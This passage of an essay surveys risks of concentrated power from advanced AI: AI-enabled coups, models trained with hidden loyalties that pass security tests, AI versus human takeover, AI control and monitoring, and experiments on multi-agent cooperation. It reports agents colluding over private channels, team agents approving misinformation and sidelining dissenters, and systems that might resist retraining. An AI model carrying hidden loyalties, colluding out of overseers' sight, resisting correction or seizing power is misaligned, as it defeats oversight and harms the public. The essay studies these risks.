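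Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish a system that shares its holder's current goals from one whose goals keep matching as the holder's plans change. A plot that takes months needs the second kind. Safety researchers have reason to want it too, because a system with fixed goals can become misaligned when people change their minds. A partially aligned system could in principle avoid both misuse and an AI takeover, but it could also be obedient enough to carry out one catastrophic order and still unreliable enough to seize power later.

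Among technical methods, they favour robustness and AI control, which means limiting and monitoring a system so that it does little harm even if it is misaligned. They consider governance more important. Less racing, outside risk assessments before release, clear liability and checks on customers should reduce the danger from both misaligned systems and misuse. They are less sure about publishing a model's weights. They also want safety tests to cover misuse by a system's designers as well as its users.

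The argument is admittedly speculative and covers only a few methods. It is also unclear how much alignment research adds to the danger. Companies earn more from an assistant that does what customers ask, so they would work on obedience even without a safety team. Research on things that sell less well, such as refusals that survive retraining, could reduce misuse overall.

### Why rulers need other people

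Many people and companies already hold a great deal of power without causing a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe should explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available ways to correct it fail. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar gave such an explanation in *AI-enabled coups*, an April 2025 report for Forethought.

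Even a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants, and they can refuse orders. In August 1991, a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. If a leader replaces these people with AI systems that obey only the leader, nobody is left to refuse. Replacing a few units in the capital may be enough for a coup if the rest of the army stays in its barracks.

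Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry that AI systems could have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company could have its systems trained to secretly serve that person while appearing to serve their buyers. Military robots with such a loyalty might pass every security test and then take part in a coup. Once AI systems do most of the design work on their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, and few employees would be able to notice.

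The remaining danger is that a few officials or executives might be the only people able to use AI that is superhuman at developing weapons, hacking, persuasion and planning. They could use it to gain power through steps that each look legal or go unnoticed, until a coup is easy.

The report recommends that AI companies write and enforce rules against using their systems to seize power, audit the systems for hidden loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several other parties. It also recommends that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers.

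Buying AI systems from several suppliers makes it more likely that at least one is compromised. Suppose each supplier independently has a 10% chance of selling systems with a hidden loyalty. If a government buys from three suppliers instead of one, the chance that at least one is compromised rises from 10% to about 27%, while the chance that two or more are compromised is only about 3%. Buying from three therefore helps if one supplier's systems cannot overcome the others, but makes things worse if they can.

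A commenter in the report's LessWrong discussion argued that a human coup would also make it easy for misaligned AI to take over. The plotters would have to trust the system to seize power for them, and they could not easily use people to monitor it. A cautious plotter might therefore hold back for fear of the AI. Better alignment would remove that fear, and with it a reason not to attempt a coup.

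### A human ruler or a machine

Such a plot could leave either a person or the AI in charge. In Forethought's early 2025 essay *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson compares the two outcomes and leans towards thinking that the AI would be less bad.

Evolution rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty when these gave them an advantage, and ordinary life often still rewards them. Developers reward AI systems largely for being helpful and kind, and can watch their behaviour far more closely than a society can watch its members. Davidson therefore expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person.

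But the people or AIs that seize power wouldn't be average ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores for how good someone's values are follow a normal distribution. People have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AI systems have a mean of 1 but a standard deviation of 3, because nobody knows much about what future systems will want. If only those scoring below −2 would seize power, the people who do so average about −2.4 and the AIs about −3.6, even though AIs have better values than people on average.

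Davidson thinks this overstates the case against AI. Whether a system seizes power depends mainly on how far it respects laws and other people's authority, and less on what it ultimately wants. Training might fail to teach it those limits and still give it aims that people mostly share. People who seize power are more likely than others to be callous and self-obsessed, and some want revenge or enjoy cruelty. But a dictator with no rivals would have fewer practical reasons to hurt anyone, and so might behave better. Davidson also expects an AI to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, though a ruler who took its advice could avoid them too.

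*Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* gives a good reason to doubt its own conclusion. Developers increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward finishing the job, and a system trained mostly on such tasks might fill the future with things worthless to people. The essay's evidence that AI systems are kind also dates from before the attacks by OpenAI's agents that alarmed Amodei in 2026. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, one participant recalled that several people there had already considered the question and judged a human takeover probably better in expectation.

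A human ruler needs breathable air and probably wants company, so a habitable Earth with people on it is likely to survive, whereas a misaligned AI might need neither air nor company. This favours the human ruler if people mainly fear extinction, but Davidson's argument is stronger if they mainly fear deliberate cruelty.

### Four conditions at once

A holder who comes to power lawfully can also fail. Stephen Casper, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in a 2022 post that to end the danger from very powerful AI for good, the group that controls it would have to be benevolent, remain stable, succeed at alignment, and exclude anyone who would cause havoc with the technology. He added that the ability to survive disasters would help if any of this went wrong.

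Casper gives no probabilities, so these numbers are only illustrative. If the four conditions are independent and each has an 80% chance of being met, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Making alignment certain raises this only to about 51%. To reach roughly 80%, each condition needs a probability of about 95%.

The conditions are probably not independent, so if each of the four has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. A wise group might do well on all four, which would raise the figure. But a group can keep others out by spying on them or breaking competition law, as Casper notes, and a group willing to do that may not be benevolent.

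A government that controls superintelligence would also have to last. According to Casper, the longest continuous government in history was the Venetian republic, which lasted 1,100 years. A government with a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling each year would have about a one-in-three chance of lasting that long. AI could make a government far more durable, but that is good only if the government is benevolent.

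Missing one condition need not mean disaster, since a good government that falls may have a decent successor. A commenter on Casper's post similarly argued that some time will pass between solving alignment and the next dangerous technology, and that politics may change a great deal in between. The 0.41 is therefore the chance of ending the danger permanently, and the chance of getting through the next few decades could be much higher.

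### When generosity costs almost nothing

Casper doubts that wealth and power make people benevolent, because most billionaires already have all they need and are not mainly altruistic. The best reply is that someone who controlled a superintelligence could be rich enough to provide for everyone without being mainly altruistic. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe a world economy 50 to 75 times the size of the 2017 economy, or about six doublings, in which 5% of the economy would be enough to give every person $40,000 a year. They note that the ten richest Americans already give away about twice that percentage.

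If such an economy doubled every year, a holder who gave away 5% of it would regain their former wealth in 27 days. Bostrom and colleagues argue that if a state could give everyone in the world an excellent life for 0.1% of its income, it hardly matters whether it gives 0.1% or 10%, as long as it gives something.

This argument is strong for food, housing and medicine, but it fails if the holder does not care about other people at all, or dislikes some of them. It also does not cover power, because sharing control with voters leaves the holder with less of it, however much the economy grows. Bostrom and colleagues point out that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without public support and keep more of the national output. A ruler could then safely let people go hungry, even if feeding everyone took only a trivial sum.

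They think people are owed a share of the benefits in any case. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear part of the risk of building a superintelligence, so in fairness she should also share in the benefits. But if nobody could compel whoever controlled the superintelligence, they could ignore that claim.

### Orders that a system would refuse

Developers could also build systems that refuse illegitimate orders, as the KGB unit did. This is promising because a system more capable than whoever controls it would be hard to trick. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that a superhuman agent with a firm goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed, but they note that its training might not cover every kind of misuse and that someone might have planted a hidden weakness in it. Buyers may also prefer a system that does as they ask.

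The deeper difficulty is that a holder who can retrain the system can remove its refusal to help with a coup. But if the system resists retraining, nobody can correct it when its judgment of what is legitimate turns out to be wrong. One compromise is a system that refuses to help with a coup but never resists being switched off or retrained, combined with a rule that several independent bodies must approve any retraining. The holder could then switch the system off but could not retrain it alone to help with a coup. This would work only while the holder could not replace or intimidate those bodies.

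A system also needs a test of legitimacy, because obeying the law is not enough to prevent the gradual seizures of power that concern Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. A law-abiding system would refuse to arrest the opposition on a president's word. It might still help the president's party draft an emergency law that postpones the election, then another that extends the emergency. Developers could tell it to refuse anything that entrenches the people in power, but then it would have to decide which ordinary reforms of the voting system do that.

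### Is a short monopoly safer than a race?

A single leader has less need to rush. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that competition encourages recklessness, which raises the danger of both AI takeover and misuse by people. Bostrom and colleagues think a path that gives one party a decisive advantage may be preferable, since that party could use it to stabilise the world if a catastrophic failure of cooperation were likely. The hope is that the leader would use the advantage briefly and then give it up.

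Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a race has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe and a monopoly has a 10% chance, but a monopolist that avoids catastrophe may never give up power. If permanent rule is half as bad as a catastrophe, the monopoly is the better choice as long as the chance of permanent rule is below about 44%. If the two are equally bad, the limit is about 22%. Both limits would be higher if a race could also end with a permanent ruler, which seems likely.

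The argument therefore depends on how the monopoly ends. In *AI 2027*, the oversight committee decides privately whether to give up its power, and no outsider can force it to. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect that perhaps one to ten people would control an aligned superintelligence built under current conditions, with few mechanisms to prevent permanent authoritarian rule. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Whoever controlled a superintelligence might need less time than that to stop anyone from catching up. For a promise to share to be binding, the rivals would have to agree to it before any of them had won.

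Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reject both the race and the monopoly. Their proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². It would also forbid clusters of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Research towards superintelligence would stop, possibly for decades, and governments could use the time to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.

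They concede that tracking chips and researchers would give governments tools for oppression, but think the present course is more dangerous. That seems right if the alternative to inspectors in data centres is ten people controlling a superintelligence, but it is less clear if the alternative is many companies with comparable systems. Algorithms also keep improving, so a training run just below the limit would produce a more capable system every year unless the ban on research held.

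### What a selfish holder would provide

Some of the benefits in optimistic scenarios don't require the holder to care about anyone else. They depend on what the holder wants and still needs from other people:

| Benefit | A company that wants profit | A government that wants to stay in office | One person who needs nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cures | Sells them to whoever can pay | Provides them to its supporters, and perhaps to allies | Develops the ones they may need |
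| Defence against engineered viruses | Sells it, mostly to governments | Provides it widely, because outbreaks cross borders | Provides it if they could catch the disease |
| Peace between states | Prefers it where war would harm trade | Imposes it on its own terms | Imposes it on their own terms |
| Income for people without work | Pays if the law makes it do so | Pays while it needs their votes | Pays if they feel like it |
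| A way to remove the holder | Courts and regulators, while they can enforce their decisions | Elections, while it accepts the results | None |

Someone who controlled a superintelligence and had no concern for others would still want a great deal of science, and would be keen to stop anyone else from misusing the technology. Peace is also likely, because a rival power would be a threat, but it could come through conquest, which the conquered people would not consider a good outcome. Access to medicine would depend on the disease, because vaccinating everyone against a plague also protects the ruler, while treating a stranger's cancer does not.

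Income, privacy, medical care for the poor and decent treatment of animals and digital minds all depend on what the holder chooses once it no longer needs workers, customers or voters. A company or government that starts in one of the first two columns can move to the third as its machines replace those people. A kind holder might provide all of these generously, and even a slightly kind one might, since they would cost so little.

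People would lose the power to make demands of whoever controls the superintelligence. A citizen with a $40,000 income that the ruler can stop at any time has good reason not to criticise the ruler, even if the ruler has never threatened anyone. They also have no protection if the ruler's views change or a worse person takes over. Until now, people who could not remove a dictator could at least expect to outlive him, but a cure for ageing would end that.

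## Experiments on cooperation among AI systems and people

People would worry less about a ruler controlling the only superintelligence if there were many such systems, each loyal to a different owner. Hanson preferred a world of many AIs in his debate with Yudkowsky. Building that world would take only intent alignment, which AI companies already work on, but loyal systems can still leave all their owners worse off.

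### Two loyal delegates

Suppose two companies fish the same lake, and each lets an AI delegate decide how much to catch. The table shows their yearly profits in millions of dollars.

| | B holds back | B overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A overfishes** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

The companies are in the same position as the two states that each considered building a new weapon. Overfishing earns a company 1 more whatever the other does, so a delegate that cares only about its owner's profit will overfish. Both delegates do, and each company earns 1, when it could have earned 3 if neither had overfished. Neither delegate has made a mistake or betrayed its owner, so making them cleverer or more loyal would not change the outcome as long as each takes the other's choice as given.

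A promise to hold back doesn't help by itself, because each delegate still gains by breaking it. But suppose the companies sign a court-enforced contract under which anyone who overfishes pays the other side 2. Overfishing alone now earns 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 from holding back. Holding back while the other side overfishes earns 0 + 2 = 2, which is more than the 1 from joining in. Both delegates therefore hold back, whatever they expect the other to do, so each owner gets 3 and nobody pays the penalty.

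Value alignment would also solve the problem. A delegate that cared equally about both companies would compare totals of 6, 4 and 2, and would always hold back. But it would earn its owner nothing against a rival that overfished, so few companies would choose to buy one. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), a mathematical study of AI systems that act for several people, separates control (whether each system serves its own person) from cooperation (how well the systems do together), and good outcomes need both.

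In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, on four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off, and told each model to maximise its own points. The more recent models nearly always made the selfish choice, whether or not they reasoned at length first. Only the oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

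The researchers then added arrangements that might make cooperation worthwhile. On their scale, 0% means everyone is selfish and 100% means everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners each round, with a record of their past games and of their past partners' games | 23% |
| New partners each round, with a record of their past games only | 32% |
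| The same partner for many rounds | 59% |
| A mediator | 70% |
| A contract with payments | 80% |

The mediator is a published rule that plays for anyone who signs up. In the fishing example, it might hold back if both companies sign up and overfish otherwise, so signing up never leaves a company as the only one holding back. The models proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on which to use. The models mostly gave self-interest as their reason for cooperating. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users keep switching to whichever model scores best. Cooperation rose to 99% or more with contracts, mediators or repeated play, and almost vanished without them.

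These results support the idea that selfish but capable systems can cooperate if someone enforces their promises. In the experiment, the game's software made the payments automatically. Companies have courts to enforce their contracts, but rival states with superintelligences would have to build an enforcer, like the treaty-enforcing AI in *AI 2027*. Even then, cooperation isn't guaranteed. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of their main arrangements can sustain full cooperation among rational players, but everyone being selfish remains a stable outcome too. The contract also serves only those who sign it, so the two fishing companies could use a similar one to fix the price of fish.

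### Sharing a lake for a year

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a group of AI systems can preserve, over many rounds, a shared resource that they could easily use up. In its simulation, GovSim, five copies of a language model fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the copies choose their catches in private, see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons, so the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons each. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish do not recover. Two other versions, with a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

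The best of the 15 models, GPT-4o, kept the resource alive for the full 12 months in 8 of 15 runs, and most models never did. Groups that could communicate overused the resource 21% less. Models also did much better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. But when a newcomer told to care only about its own profit joined an established group, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%.

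Piatti and colleagues traced most failures to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their catches. A superintelligence would not have that trouble, so this failure is weak evidence about the future. But better reasoning can cause a different failure. In a public goods game, players contribute to a shared pot that benefits everyone, and each is tempted to let the others contribute. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that ordinary language models cooperated about as well as people in such a game, while models trained to reason at length often could not sustain cooperation. The reasoning models may have understood the game better, since a player who considers only its own points does best by not contributing. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) also cites evidence that capable models can fail to coordinate even when they would lose nothing by doing so.

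People who share fisheries often make rules for themselves, and recent versions of GovSim let the agents do the same. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, had five agents write laws as short computer programs, test them on a copy of the game and pass them by majority vote. The laws bound every agent and could limit catches, impose fines, move money between agents or expel a member. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a month and dropped out if it ran short with no savings left. Rehm tested eight models five times each.

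When the lake could supply 50 units a month and the group needed 35, the group lasted the year with nobody starving in 30 of 40 runs with laws, compared with 21 of 40 without them. The improvement is suggestive but no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In a harsher version, the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 units a month, enough for four agents. One run in 40 avoided starvation with laws, and none did without them.

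The agents often proposed expelling someone, which was the obvious remedy, and then voted it down. When the preview of a law named the agent to be expelled, the law passed only 1.6% of the time. Rehm then put one expulsion law to a vote repeatedly under controlled conditions. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named a victim who would leave at once, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen later and the preview showed no victim. Even when voters could read the law's full text, they approved the delayed version much more often than the immediate one. Whoever designs the ballot for a group of AI agents may therefore have considerable power over its decisions.

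Two variations are relevant to the optimistic scenarios. In one, a single agent could pass laws without a vote. Every proposed expulsion went through, but the group avoided starvation in only 6 of 40 runs. In the other, the group began with a reserve of 100 units, and the agents almost stopped proposing expulsions. Nobody starved in 11 runs, and in 10 of those all five members stayed. As optimists expect, extra wealth made it much less urgent to choose who should lose. But the group was short by at most 7 units a month, or 84 over the year, so careful fishing and a law to share out the reserve could have fed everyone in all 40 runs.

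A shared goal also does not guarantee an equal division. *Kant-Q* (2026) describes agents, not language models, that learn to fish in GovSim by trial and error. When each agent learned separately but was rewarded for the group's total catch, the lake survived and the agents averaged 113 tons each over the year. They had learned how much the group should take, but they divided it unequally and took more than the sustainable amount in 16% of their monthly catches. When all the agents had to follow one learned rule, each caught exactly 120 tons, the most that five equal fishers can each catch sustainably. A single rule is fair here because the agents are identical, but it would be less fair if one of them were ill and needed more.

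Real parties are rarely equal in power. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), no earlier experiment with groups of language models had given one agent the formal right to take everything left in the shared pool, so the older results are weak evidence about a company or state that could do so.

### Well-behaved models in groups

The agents in these games had separate interests. A team with a common goal might be safer, especially if its members check one another's work. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single model with a team of copies of that model. Its main tests used Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic trains to follow a constitution, a public statement of how the model should behave.

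In ten tasks, the team was a consultancy whose managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based each task on a case in which a US agency had taken action against a company. For example, one client was a regional bank that wanted to grow, an aim that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, a team of programmers built a system to recommend news articles, some of them false, or one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Ethical choices cost money in these two tasks because false articles attracted more views and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

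The teams did better than single models on the business goals but worse on ethics. Human raters scored the ethics of 74 proposals without knowing which came from teams. Single models averaged 0.72 out of 1 and teams averaged 0.38. Single models refused more of the jobs, which explains some of the difference, but 78% of the gap in the researchers' automated scores remained after they excluded refusals.

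Records of the agents' work suggest how this happened. Managers divided each job into small parts, and an agent responsible only for financial projections did not consider whom the plan might hurt. Some agents objected, but their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed recommending as much misinformation as possible, and a second agent, which had written a more balanced program, approved the proposal.

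With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics penalty for working as a team fell from 0.48 to about 0.05 in the consultancy task and from 0.15 to about 0.01 in the sepsis task, but it stayed at 0.14 in the news task. Shen and colleagues also found no consistent penalty in two OpenAI models, partly because one scored badly on ethics even when it worked alone. Better training of individual models can therefore improve a team, though not reliably.

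Large groups may also go wrong because their members copy one another. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave 50 copies of a model a choice between two opposed opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. At each step, one copy saw a list of what all the others supported and picked a side. The researchers tested nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. Let *m* be the lead of the first opinion, from −1 when everyone supports the second to 1 when everyone supports the first. The chance that a copy picks the first opinion is close to

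½ × [1 + tanh(*β* × (*m* + *h*))],

where *h* is the model's own leaning, *β* is how strongly it follows the crowd, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose that *h* is 0.1 and *β* is 2. In an evenly divided group, a copy picks the first opinion about 60% of the time. If 95% of the group supports the second opinion, the copy picks the first only about 4% of the time. The group then stays with the second opinion, even though its members would have favored the first from an even start. For this value of *β*, a group can get stuck this way whenever the leaning is weaker than about 0.27.

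For Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where this can happen, and for an OpenAI model about 30% did. Outsiders could exploit the effect. De Marzo and colleagues took a group of 50 agents, added 35 that never changed their opinion, and later removed those 35. On a question about gender identity, the group adopted the added agents' opinion and kept it after they were removed. On a question about energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

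In this study, "aligned" means only that a model follows its default opinion. Some of the choices were harmless, such as pizza or pasta, and a group that abandons its default on a contested question has not necessarily become worse. The copies also had no memory and gave no reasons, so the experiment measures only a tendency to follow the majority. Even so, a minister who consulted 50 copies of one model that could see each other's answers would not get 50 independent opinions.

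Private communication is another possible weakness. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave teams of agents a shared task, such as assigning software jobs or transferring patients between hospitals, and opened a private channel between two of the agents without telling them to use it against the others. In 11 of the 19 models tested, the pair did better relative to its teammates with the channel than without it. This is weak evidence, because about half of the models would show some gain by chance if the channel had no effect. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, the number rose to 15, which would be unlikely by chance.

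The private channel had little effect on the team's total result unless the researchers had told the pair to look after itself. The experiment also can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of an extra chance to talk. It shows fairly clearly that models will collude when told to, but not that they tend to collude without being told to. Colluding groups did best when they included the agent that controlled the hospitals' shared supplies. Reading the private messages and checking agents' claims against shared records both reduced collusion, so human overseers have some practical defences, at least while they can understand the messages.

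### An AI mediator between people

AI may be more useful for helping people cooperate with one another. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, a 2024 paper in *Science*, Tessler and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote their opinion on a public policy question. The system drafted several statements that the group might accept, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the most promising. The members criticised the statement, and the system revised it.

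More than 5,700 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were somewhat less divided afterwards. That preference is modest, since two equally good mediators would each be preferred half the time, but a machine that does as well as a person could serve thousands of groups at once.

However, the participants did not have to accept less than they wanted, as some people must when wealth is divided, because a statement about public policy binds nobody. The three groups that could outvote one another in an endless cycle might all agree that "everyone deserves a fair share" and still disagree about the shares. The system also worked for the whole group. If each member had brought a loyal AI delegate, they would first have had to agree on a neutral mediator, and whoever controlled the mediator could have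 favoured one side by choosing among statements that were all barely acceptable.

### Does alignment carry over to a group?

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann draws on several of these experiments to argue that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems is not necessarily aligned. If developers align the group, the same question arises about how it deals with other groups, governments and the public. One of his examples is software that sends police to the places with the most recorded crime. Officers find more crime where they patrol, so the records grow and the software sends even more officers there. This loop can keep escalating even if the records are accurate for every place the police visit. In another example, a public consultation receives so many AI-written comments that officials cannot read them, although each comment is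 reasonable to send.

Großmann acknowledges that none of the studies showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. All the models tested were also far from superintelligent, and most were well behind the best systems of late 2026. The experiments therefore don't show that fully aligned superintelligences would fail as a group. The fishing example is enough to show that intent-aligned systems can fail this way, because two perfectly loyal delegates ruin the lake. The question is still open for value alignment. Delegates that cared equally about everyone would have spared the lake, and the Opus 4.5 results suggest that better individual models can make better teams.

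*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that greater ability will solve the problem of cooperation. Developers train and test AI against a world that does not react, such as old texts and fixed sets of questions, but once a system is in use, other people and machines adjust to it. In the paper's hypothetical example, three competing booking services in San Francisco learn to make phantom reservations so that their users always get a table. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants, prices rise, and hundreds of people cannot eat out, although every system has done its job. The more aggressively a system exploits patterns in past behaviour, the faster others abandon those patterns. The paper also cites real cases, including pricing programs that learned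 to keep prices above the competitive level without explicit agreement.

A superintelligence might be able to predict these reactions, but Trivedi and colleagues object that nobody has data on how the world responds to a system that has never existed, that people change their behaviour when they know someone is predicting it, and that there are too many parties for the calculation to be manageable. Even a correct prediction would give the people affected no say in the result, so they might refuse to accept it. These are serious difficulties for current methods, but the conclusion follows partly from how the paper defines the extreme case of such a superintelligence, as one that can anticipate everything except the responses to its own deployment. Game-playing programs already learn against opponents that adapt, and developers could train more general systems similarly.

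Defenders of a single machine say that many interacting systems can race, collude or reach a deadlock, and that one well-aligned system would be easier to make safe. Trivedi and colleagues answer that a single system must still deal with people and institutions that respond to it, and that if its alignment is slightly wrong, no other system can catch the error. The first point is weaker, because a single system could overrule anyone who resisted it. The second matches Bostrom's warning that a bad singleton would be hard to reform.

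In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without any AI seizing power or disobeying its owner. A ruler who no longer needs people has less reason to provide for them, and they think the same is true of economies, governments and cultures as AI replaces workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. Competition pushes even reluctant companies and governments to replace people with AI. The losses can reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws, which may then make it harder for former workers to claim a share of that wealth.

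None of the experiments tests this argument, which is about whole societies over many years. They show that enforceable contracts help those who sign them. In the fishing example, the contract protects the lake and gives each company a profit of 3, but the crews that the AI systems replaced did not sign it. To get a share of the profit, they would have to persuade a government to tax the companies.

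## Events and surveys from 2025 and 2026

The crews in the fishing example had no part in the contract that saved the lake. Young mathematicians were in a similar position in 2026, when AI systems began solving famous problems faster than universities could decide how to respond. Their case concerns distribution. Three other cases, on relations between states, misuse and government, help to show whether a social problem gets easier once AI has dealt with the related technical problem.

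These four cases were hand-picked and probably lean towards trouble, since a welcome result such as a new proof gets less news coverage. They are also poor evidence about a singleton, because none of the systems was superintelligent or supreme, and each had an owner with competitors. They bear more directly on the weaker claim that very capable AI will solve other problems while serving whoever owns it.

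### Correct proofs and uncertain careers

In May 2026 an AI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In August OpenAI announced ten advances in mathematics and computer science. In September an AI generated a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In October OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to other open problems.

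A proof is unusually easy to share, because anyone can read it and no reader uses it up. If ability alone could settle a question of distribution, mathematics would be a good place to see it. But mathematicians depend on academic posts, grants and credit for ideas, all of which are limited.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, accept that AI can now solve major problems, but their complaint is about the purpose of solving them. People who solved famous problems had usually found a new idea, which others then spent years simplifying until students could learn it from a textbook. A company that treats a problem as a benchmark has little reason to wait for that process. The signatories add that companies often rush to announce solutions without citing the earlier work behind them, which raises questions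 of plagiarism. Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that the declaration came a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems.

The title refers to a misalignment between mathematicians and companies. The models did what the companies asked, so intent alignment worked. The companies used solved problems as a measurable proxy for understanding, much as the imaginary council counted homes and overlooked parks.

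Other mathematicians disagree with the medallists. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who predicts that the objections will not age well. Nguyen agrees that understanding is the point, but notes that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He says it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI produces, and doesn't think that is necessarily a fault. This is a fair point about knowledge, but it leaves open who will pay mathematicians to do the interpreting.

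People without permanent jobs have the most at stake. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports answers that three mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. About 85% were graduate students, and the rest were postdocs, researchers on short contracts after a doctorate. One question asked whether they had become more or less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the last couple of months. Of the 266 who answered, 69.9% said less likely.

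Brandenberger and colleagues warn that the survey is informal. They circulated the form through colleagues, mailing lists and conference chats, so worried people may have been keener to fill it in. If worried people were twice as likely to respond as others, the true share would be about 54%, and if they were three times as likely, about 44%. The share would also include someone whose chance of staying fell only from 90% to 89%, and people who expect to leave often stay. On the other hand, almost everyone answered before OpenAI released its 700 solutions.

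In the written answers, one respondent expected universities to choose AI over postdocs because a postdoc's salary was, by the respondent's estimate, twenty times a professor's AI bill. Another feared that if hiring committees kept their old criteria, the job market would become a struggle between those who could afford the most powerful models and those who couldn't. Personal money already plays a part in access, since 62% of those who described how they paid for a subscription used at least some of their own.

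A third described a visiting graduate student who heard about a laboratory's unfinished work and later sent its head an AI-generated proof for one of the problems, which the group had agreed to work on in the traditional way. Nobody in the story disputes the proof, but the laboratory had no rule about whether a guest may do this or whose result it would be.

The Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics, an attempt by mathematicians to write rules, grew out of a workshop in September 2025 and appeared in June 2026 (Leiden University, 2026). Quanta Magazine reported in November that the declaration reserves credit for human beings, while OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author. A hiring committee comparing three applicants could therefore meet three conventions for crediting the same kind of help. The medallists wrote their own text in about a week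 and regretted not having time to consult more widely. The Leiden consultation took nine months, during which the problem changed a good deal.

The mathematician Matt Baker is much happier with the technology in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026). Baker calls it a fantastic tool "at this stage in my career" and uses it to prove theorems, write software and proofread exams, but still wants colleagues to work out quickly what needs protecting before it is lost. An established professor and a second-year student can agree that an AI-generated proof is correct and useful, yet have opposite interests in how many more will follow.

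### Who may copy whom

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported that month. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. The technique is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing systems.

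Distillation passes on much of an expensive model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Whether that is theft or the ordinary spread of knowledge depends on who owns what a model has learned. The medallists similarly complain that AI systems draw on a vast body of human work and that companies do not always say whose work they use.

In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. An unnamed American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers thought it was one of several factors.

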